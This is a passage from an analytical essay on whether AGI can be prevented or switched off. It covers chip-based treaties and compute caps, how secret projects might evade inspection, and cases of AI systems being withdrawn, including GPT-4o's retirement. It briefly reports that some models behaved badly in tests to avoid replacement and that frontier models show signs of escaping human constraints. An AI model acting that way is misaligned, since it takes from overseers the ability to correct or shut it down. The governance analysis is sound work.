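California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but the law doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

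US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, according to Mills. The bill, which is not law, would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million a year for a single continuing violation. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year could pay that and continue, so the bill would deter a race to AGI only if courts or the board could also order work to stop.

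### Chips as a point of control

Developers in different countries answer to different laws, but they nearly all depend on the same few suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, describes this supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a production process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need, and ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Rules for these few firms could therefore affect almost every large AI project in the world. The main exception is China's growing chip industry.

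Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and easy to count. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, bases much of his case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) on this difference. He argues that AGI is avoidable partly because building it takes so much hardware.

The United States already restricts chip exports to hold back Chinese AI developers, who for a time got round the rules by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses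 access to rented chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

If each new Moonshot model improved on the last by as much as before, the company would fall another six months behind its old schedule every year. That is a large delay for one company, though the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate it. But Moonshot was already behind the leading developers, and the rule is meant to keep American companies ahead, so it does not slow the developers most likely to build AGI first. The same suppliers could also cut off American companies, but only if the US government wanted them to.

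### Distillation and small training runs

A developer short of chips can save a lot of computation by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters, November 2026).

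Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens controls meant to preserve a lead, but it matters less to a ban that also stops the leaders. If every frontier project stopped, distillation could spread existing abilities to more developers, but they would need another method to surpass those abilities.

In the appendix to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre also closes a loophole by counting the computation that went into a teacher model toward the total for any model distilled from it. A model trained with 10^24 operations on the outputs of one that took 2 × 10^27 would therefore count as slightly above 2 × 10^27. This works if developers report where their training data came from, but a company that has secretly collected a rival's outputs won't report it.

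Limits on training compute can also miss models that advance the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

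SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 training operations, and SB 53 kept it. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore too small to count as frontier models under either, so Newsom's objection looks stronger than it did in 2024. The European threshold has held up better. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list.

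Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can run thousands of experiments to find a better method and then train the final model with little compute. A limit on how many chips a developer controls would restrict those experiments, but a limit on the size of a single training run would not affect most of them.

### A draft treaty, clause by clause

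MIRI's draft treaty limits chips, training runs and research together. It followed *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft dates from November 2025 and has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. Its main clauses are these:

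1. Compute limits (Article IV). Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
2. Chip registration (Articles V and VI). Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It updates its register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and sellers normally have to refuse countries outside the treaty.
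3. Checks on use (Article VII). Inspectors use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to tell whether chips are running existing models, which stays legal, or training new ones. If they can't tell, the chips stay off.
4. Limits on research (Articles VIII and IX). Countries restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Applied research, for example on medical diagnosis, continues. Officials interview researchers and may place auditors in high-risk organisations.
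5. Inspections and informants (Article X). A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the Executive Council agrees to an inspection, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers and their families can claim asylum.
6. Enforcement (Articles XI and XII). Members start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that never signed.
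7. Withdrawal (Article XV). A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The chip limits help enforce the compute limits. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape registration is nearly useless for forbidden training.

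MIRI deliberately set the limit low, at 10^24, because nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. The draft therefore aims to stop development before AGI can automate AI research. It does not switch off existing models, so it challenges the claim that any AI that can be built will be built, but not the claim that it will be kept running.

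MIRI thinks a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses about the time to reach today's frontier, not AGI. They show why a treaty meant to last for decades must be enforceable against countries that refuse to join.

### Aguirre's caps and two broader appeals

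Aguirre would leave more AI development legal. The limits in the *How to not build AGI* chapter of Keep the Future Human start at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model, which is roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. They could be designed to block connections to unapproved chips, or to run a model only while a regulator keeps renewing its licence. The regulator could then shut down a running model, which MIRI's limits on training don't make possible, so this design also affects whether an AI is kept running once built.

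The compute caps are aimed mainly at superintelligence. Aguirre admits that a cap is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless the limit is quite low, and Kaplan's figures support this concern, since most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of the proposed maximum. For AGI, Aguirre relies more on liability and licensing. Anyone who builds or runs a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be liable for harm without proof of fault, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by proving that its system lacks one of the three properties or is safe to control. Courts could also order dangerous work to stop.

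Liability works well when the company that caused the harm survives to pay for it. It is a weak deterrent to someone who expects either enormous profits or human extinction, because no one would be left to claim damages after an extinction. In that case, regulators would have to rely mainly on licensing before development.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to MIRI's paper. The statement doesn't specify how to carry out the prohibition, and MIRI's paper offers its treaty as one way to do so.

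The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a gentler proposal on 30 November 2026. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). A developer that kept its AGI under human control could apparently build it without breaking the compact.

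| Proposal | Limit on training | Who checks | Strongest sanction | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors | Military force | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Aguirre's plan | 10^27 operations, adjustable | Regulators, through chips and their makers | Disabled chips, criminal liability | Open, if people later choose controllable AGI |
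| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on superintelligence, with no number | Not specified | Not specified | On scientific consensus and public support |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | Independent checkers | None announced | No limit to end |

### Secret projects

MIRI's draft would be less effective against a hidden state project than against a hidden company. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but is unsure about 1,000 and expects great difficulty below 100. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days and perform about 3 × 10^25 in a year. About 3,200 would reach 10^26 in a year, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. So a project that inspectors might well miss could train a model on a similar scale to those, if it had comparable methods and data.

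The draft relies on several kinds of evidence, so a cheat has to defeat all of them. Investigators would compare sales records with the chip register, and any of the engineers involved might claim asylum and talk. That is probably enough to stop a company, but a government could hide chips before the register opened and keep its engineers on a military base. The inspection rule makes such cheating harder to detect, because the Executive Council acts only by consensus. If China suspected an American site, the United States could block the inspection, and China could do the same for a Chinese site. Each would then have to rely on its own spies.

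The chips Aguirre proposes would report their location and would not work in large unapproved clusters, which would make them much harder to hide. He thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version of these controls. MIRI is less optimistic and cites an estimate that security able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, manufacturers would keep selling chips that a government could hide and use freely.

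### Cheaper training

The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, and each proposal has to account for this. *Keep the Future Human* would allow regulators to lower the caps, but concedes that the caps will get harder to maintain as hardware improves and may eventually stop mattering. MIRI's proposal goes further and would ban research that makes training more efficient. MIRI estimates that perhaps 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But MIRI acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

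The research ban also looks weaker than it did in 2025. MIRI could reasonably write then that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the short research tasks its staff gave them. If a treaty lets everyone keep running such models, people can use them for the research it forbids. Inspectors would have to monitor what the models are working on, which MIRI calls harder than spotting a training run. This is a strong reason to think that a treaty signed in 2028 would need to be stricter than the 2025 draft and would be harder to negotiate.

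### Defection

If China or the United States signed the draft treaty and later decided to withdraw, it would still have enormous data centres on its own soil, so it could expel the inspectors and start training almost at once. MIRI considered having every country dismantle its AI chips and chip factories, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. It chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using them for existing AI, which makes the treaty easier to sign, although it also makes it easier to break.

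The threat of force does little to solve this between superpowers. A coalition could credibly threaten a data centre in a small country, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But bombing a data centre in China or America would risk nuclear war, so each would have reason to doubt that the other would do it. MIRI mentions alternatives that seem more promising between superpowers. Each could install a switch in the other's clusters that would permanently disable them, or both could move important clusters to third countries, which could confiscate them from a country that broke the agreement.

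Aguirre's expiring licences have a similar effect, because a country that left the treaty would have its chips stop working. The licences work best against countries that buy their chips from others. China is trying to become self-sufficient in chips, and every American export control gives it another reason to do so. Restricting chips to preserve a national lead may therefore weaken control over the chip supply, which is the tool a treaty would need most.

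### Concentration of power

Critics worry that officials with the power to track chips and researchers would use that power for other purposes. MIRI accepts the risk and suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. It thinks having no treaty would be worse, because one to ten people might then control the first superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is fifty years away, people would live under the monitoring for decades before the monitoring prevented anything.

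The draft also gives the United States and China a privileged position. Its technical body may grant exceptions to the training limit for purposes such as medical technology, and only members of the Executive Council can veto them. The two countries could therefore agree to approve projects for themselves that they forbid to India or France. Other countries might still accept this, as most have accepted a small group of recognised nuclear powers, but they would have a lasting grievance.

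Aguirre would limit monitoring to basic readings from the chips, without access to anyone's data or models, and would let outsiders inspect the monitoring software. This would protect privacy better than MIRI's on-site inspectors would. But whoever renews the licences could also switch off a political opponent's AI, and a society that depended on AI would find that power hard to resist.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

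Any of these treaties would depend most on political will. MIRI wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. Aguirre expects that only an intense public education campaign or a major AI disaster would change governments' minds.

China's public position on AI changed in November 2026. On 3 November its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong,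 November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

China's warning is some evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously, because a party that expected to win the race safely would have little reason to publish it. It may also be an attempt to slow American companies that are ahead. Beijing has not offered to stop, and a country can adopt safety standards for AI systems and still build AGI. The obvious test would be whether China accepted foreign inspectors in its data centres and the United States accepted Chinese ones.

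### A ban for good or a long delay

None of the main proposals is meant to prevent superintelligence forever. MIRI's draft has no end date, but MIRI would lift the restrictions once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments could control misuse. It expects this to take "potentially decades", and the last stage of its plan is the safe introduction of superintelligence. Aguirre would leave the choice to a later, better-informed public. The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence could end once its two conditions are met.

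People who want a treaty can accept that AGI will probably come eventually and still reject every forecast that it will come soon. The treaties they propose also need to do much less than a permanent ban would. A treaty that held for thirty years and then collapsed would have failed to prevent AGI, but it might have given safety researchers the time they needed. Every later government would have to uphold a permanent ban, and the ban would have to keep working as AI became cheaper to build. Neither MIRI nor Aguirre explains how that could happen.

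Even a delay of decades looks difficult on present evidence. MIRI believed that its treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, in 2025. That is plausible if frontier AI needed very large clusters and models couldn't do much research, but both conditions had weakened a year later. A treaty could still slow AI greatly, because large-scale experiments need chips that only a few companies can make. But the longer countries wait, the more hardware inspectors will have to find, and the smaller the projects they will have to detect.

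## Why AI systems are kept running or withdrawn

If every law and treaty failed and somebody built AGI, people could still turn it off. Anyone who makes the full inevitability claim has to believe that at least some people won't. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to turn off an AGI, but companies, courts and governments have been withdrawing lesser AI systems for years.

### Landry's argument

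The philosopher Forrest Landry holds that once general AI exists, people's tendency to keep it running becomes overwhelming. Remmelt Ellen, who has rewritten Landry's dense notes for a wider audience, defends the same view, which is part of a larger theory called substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material of an AI, such as its chips. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, so the only way to be safe from general AI is not to build it.

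In ordinary language, the argument runs like this:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI lasts only if someone or something keeps repairing and replacing its parts.
2. Some designs are better than others at securing their own upkeep, for example because they earn more money or break down less. Owners copy those designs and drop the rest, so the survivors are good at surviving even if no machine wants to survive.
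3. Owners hand more and more of the upkeep to machines, because machines are cheaper and competitors are doing the same.
4. Each handover is small and the process takes two or three generations, so there is never an obvious moment to stop.
5. Eventually machines run the mines, factories and power stations, and people have no practical way to turn them off.

Landry explained most of this to the podcaster Jim Rutt in March 2023 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 181*). He compared the machines to the first living cells. Those cells had no wish to reproduce, but every cell alive today descends from cells that reproduced. Chip factories already illustrate the third step by keeping people out of their clean rooms, because dust and moisture ruin the chips.

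Rutt asked what would happen if humanity converted in 2035 to a religion that forbade electricity. Landry agreed that this would stop the AI, at least in the short term. Landry also accepted that people could insist on staying involved in design and the supply chain, but expected competition to gradually weaken that barrier, because every lapse would make the machines slightly harder to remove.

On this account, people could stop AI during the first few decades but don't want to. Later they can't stop it, though they might want to by then. The persistence step depends only on the first period at first, and it could hold even if Landry is wrong about the second. It also doesn't require AI to be dangerous, since people would have good reason to keep a safe and useful system running.

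### Objections to the theory

Landry's argument that nobody could prevent the later stages relies partly on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will behave in some specified way. Landry infers that nobody could reliably check whether an AI is safe. But engineers can limit themselves to programs they know how to check, as they do with some railway software. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prove that control is impossible, though it may still turn out to be, because nobody knows how to check a large neural network in this way.

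Will Petillo summarised the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* without taking a side on whether it is true. Readers disagreed most about the claim that an AI would need more control over its own parts than any system can have. One objected that small errors don't have to add up, because people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within limits, and a more intelligent operator should do better. A defender replied that backups work well in aviation, where the software isn't constantly changing, but an AGI would keep learning and changing.

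Ellen makes a related point about error correction. A computer can easily detect and repair a flipped bit in its memory, but no comparable test exists for a harmful side effect of thousands of interacting factories. The errors that remain will be the ones the checks can't detect. This is a good reason to think control would be difficult, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors would build up into a catastrophe. That depends on how strongly selection favours them, which Ellen doesn't measure. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years, but this is also a judgment and doesn't follow from the theory.

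Other critics say that an AI that cared about people would foresee the problem and change course, or shut itself down. Ellen replies that this assumes what is in dispute, that an AI could keep its effects in line with its values for that long. A more sympathetic critic thinks the theory describes a plausible future but not a logically necessary one, because human societies have sometimes resisted dangerous incentives for generations. Ellen answers that a human child learns to behave partly because it depends on its parents, whereas AGI would not depend on us.

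That reply works only once the machines are self-sufficient. Until then, every AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and people can select against designs they find dangerous. The theory therefore gives little reason to think AGI would be impossible to turn off in its early years. Its account of incentives is more convincing and doesn't depend on the claims about what is impossible in principle.

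### Economic dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process but does not claim that it is inevitable. It argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice weaken, and institutions no longer need people's cooperation to function. For example, a government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to workers who wanted the AI turned off.

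Dependence can make withdrawal expensive long before that. Suppose an owner compares the yearly harm from a system, H, with the cost of removing it. The system is worth B more each year than the best alternative, and switching to that alternative costs S, spread over T years. Withdrawal makes sense if:

H > B + S/T

Let B be $1 million and T five years. In the system's first months, the staff still remember the old way of working, so S might be only $2 million, and the owner should withdraw the system if it does more than $1.4 million of harm a year. Ten years later, those staff have retired and other systems rely on the output. If S has risen to $50 million, the threshold is $11 million a year. The system is no more useful than before, but it must now do almost eight times as much harm before withdrawing it makes sense.

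This is a modest version of Kaczynski's prediction, which Joy quoted, that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. But S is large only if nothing else can do the work. If a competitor's model could take over next week, withdrawing a particular model would cause little disruption, even if the economy depended heavily on AI. Dependence on AI therefore protects the technology in general much more than any one system.

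Owners also don't bear all the harm. If a fraud detection system wrongly accuses thousands of people, most of the harm falls on the accused, and an agency that counts only its own costs will keep the system running too long.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the formula above, S is lowest when people know least about H.

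Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. AI models do fairly well by that standard, because companies replace them so often that a particular model rarely has time to become indispensable. The changes people make around the models are harder to reverse. A company that has dismissed its translators can switch translation models in an afternoon, but rehiring the translators would take longer.

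### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can stop a model for every customer at once if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, but it can't delete other people's copies of published weights. If 1,000 people hold copies and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete them, the chance that no copy remains is about 1 in 23,000.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so Italians with suitable hardware could still run R1 themselves without sending DeepSeek any data. Weights can also become public without the developer's permission. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

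Publishing a model makes it nearly certain that somebody will have a copy they could run in ten years' time. It is less certain that anybody will run it, because most people lose interest in an old model when a better one comes out. If the model is dangerous, the possibility alone may worry a government, since one person with a grudge could rent a data centre and start it again.

### One model or the capability

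Companies often turn off AI models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the models the company is removing from its service for developers, with a shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement for each. On 18 November 2025, for example, OpenAI gave developers 91 days to move from chatgpt-4o-latest to gpt-5.1-chat-latest. Developers using one of its small coding models got 60 days.

The claim that "nobody will turn it off" is false of individual models, but the persistence step is about the capability, which normally passes to a better model. Withdrawing a model is stronger evidence against persistence if people accept a much less capable replacement.

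### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Governments have more often withdrawn a system without replacing it with a better one. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled automated decision systems. Such systems make decisions or help officials make them, for example about who may be committing benefit fraud. The researchers looked for cases between February and September 2020 by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They studied 12 of the cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

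In 31 of the 61 cases, public bodies had used the system before stopping it. They dropped nine systems after a trial and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Only the first 31 cases are direct evidence about whether AI systems are kept running once they are in use. Several factors could contribute to one decision, so the counts below add up to more than 61.

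| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
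| Other | 5 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |

Public bodies' doubts that a system worked contributed to about half of the cancellations in the study, more than any other reason. A government would not have this reason to withdraw AGI, which by definition would be good at most intellectual work, but it might still withdraw AGI for being dangerous or unjust.

Even bad systems have lasted for years. Australia's robodebt scheme sent people thousands of incorrect demands to repay welfare benefits, and the government kept it for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Michigan used a faulty fraud detection system for two years, during which false accusations drove some people into bankruptcy. In Indiana, a contract tied the state to a benefits system that didn't work as promised, which led to a long court battle with the supplier. Owners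 this slow to give up a failing system will probably be slower to give up one that makes money.

Redden and colleagues searched only for cancelled systems, so their study can't show what share of systems governments cancel. They also counted pauses and permanent cancellations together, and their search ended in 2020, before officials had chatbots.

### How campaigns against algorithms succeed

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) also covers campaigns that failed. The researchers chose 40 algorithms that critics had tried to stop, using incident databases, earlier research and conversations with experts, and built a timeline for each. They counted 24 of the 40 as abandoned, including any product that at least one customer had dropped. That 60% isn't a success rate for campaigns in general, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from many different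 fields.

The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order: discovery of the algorithm or its harms, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue with the owner, decision and death. Owners of consumer products gave in faster than public agencies did, because users could see what the product was doing and complain, while people assessed by a government system often didn't know it existed. Once a system was publicized, though, an agency could drop it quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting an algorithm for screening reports of child abuse, and decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story about it.

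Most of the 24 ended because an owner chose to stop. Going to court took years and a lot of money. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their care budgets.

Johnson and colleagues also found that owners could abandon a stand-alone product such as a chatbot much more easily than an algorithm that other processes relied on. They call the disruption from abandoning such an algorithm a "domino effect" and advise owners to plan and pay for a fallback in advance. This supports the idea behind the cost S, although the study doesn't measure it.

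Some products came back under another name. In 2020, Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. The decision applied only to Los Angeles, and dozens of other American cities still had contracts with the company when it renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software.

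### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no way to keep out young children. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

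The regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT, which was already very popular, within five months of its launch. But the regulator wanted the company to comply with privacy law, not to end the service, and ChatGPT returned four weeks later with much the same abilities. It remained available in most other countries throughout.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT also gave an early sign of dependence on AI. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. Their output then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for getting round internet blocks increased. ChatGPT was only four months old, so these programmers had recently worked without it. People who had never worked without AI would probably take longer to adjust.

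### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said these customers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's style.

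The protests continued under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as having built a workflow around the model, and 27% expressed emotional attachment. Since 6% expressed both, roughly two-thirds expressed neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts by theme and found that 15% were mainly about people's experiences with the model. A similar share concerned how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it. Many people were apparently angry about how the company had treated them as well as about losing the model.

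*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o is a good example. Critics had accused a version of it of flattering users too much, and this agreeableness gave OpenAI a reason to replace the model but also led people to defend it.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The group was still small, however, and OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more of the warmth that people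 missed.

Protests from customers who loved GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months and changed its successors. But OpenAI had little reason to keep paying for it once most customers had switched to other models. After withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the company still offered it to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

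### Keeping the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models. Its reasons included users' attachment to old models, the models' value for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited tests in which some models had behaved badly to avoid being replaced.

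Anthropic did not promise to keep the models running, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. A preserved model does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips again, so it can go unused for decades and still be restored. This could make owners more willing to turn a model off, because they could undo a mistake. But a regulator that wanted to get rid of a dangerous model permanently would have to order its deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021 when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete its facial recognition algorithms, which the company had developed with users' photos without proper consent.

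### Systems that ended for good

Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. It cut many people's hours severely, and when one person asked why, nobody in the state government could explain. Officials resisted the campaign against the algorithm, but a state court invalidated it, and Arkansas gave it up after about three years. The state then had to train human assessors quickly. Johnson and colleagues recount that it paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of other people in a similar position got nothing. The supplier paid nothing and could keep selling its work elsewhere.

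An accident helped to end the driverless taxi service run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and blamed the cost of expansion and the competition. Its competitor Waymo was still carrying passengers in San Francisco then.

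These two cases show that people sometimes turn off a working AI system for good. Neither the $10 billion already spent nor a determined state bureaucracy was enough to keep these systems running. But the capability survived both times, and a competitor's success was one of the reasons for giving up in the taxi market.

### A system on which an economy depends

Suppose that in 2040 most companies, hospitals and government offices rely on AGI from four suppliers, and one supplier's model turns out to be dangerous. If customers can move to the other three, a regulator could probably order that model off within days or weeks, as Italy did with ChatGPT. Users would complain, but they could still work. If the danger comes from something that all four models share, the regulator would have to turn off all of them. Nobody has ever tried to withdraw an AI capability on that scale, because no AI has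 yet given governments a strong enough reason.

The experience of other industries suggests that such a shutdown would be very costly but might be possible. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident in 2011, yet it ran no reactors between September 2013 and August 2015. It imported more gas, burned more coal and saved electricity. It could do so because it had other power stations ready and people who knew how to run them. Once the immediate fear had passed, it began to restart the reactors.

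For AGI, the equivalent of those power stations would be people who could still do the work, along with older and safer software. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to manage without AGI for a month, but it would have to pay them every year, even if nothing went wrong. A competitor that dismissed its staff would have lower costs. Unless regulators required all organizations to keep a fallback, competition would gradually push them to drop it. This part of Landry's argument seems most likely to be right.

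If most of the economy adopts AGI slowly, then for some years withdrawing it would cause fairly little disruption. The developer can use AGI in its own research at once, so it would become dependent first. It would also be the first to see signs of danger, and would lose the most by turning the system off.

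## Experiments and surveys on willingness to stop AI

Even if a society could do without an AI, someone would have to be willing to turn it off. Psychologists have tested this willingness on a very small scale by asking people to switch off a robot they had just played with. Pollsters have asked far more people whether they want AI development to stop, and a few pollsters have asked whether people expect it to.

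### Switching off a robot that objects

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, recruited 49 people, most of them connected with a Dutch technical university. Each played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with a cat-like robot that gave either good or bad suggestions and was either polite or pushy. The researchers had told them that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When an experimenter told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, it begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

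All 38 participants with usable results switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Each group had only 8 to 11 people and the times varied widely, so the true difference could easily be smaller or larger than threefold. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show what difference the begging made. Participants were alone with the robot, and nobody pressed them after the first instruction, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says an observing scientist forced everyone to comply.

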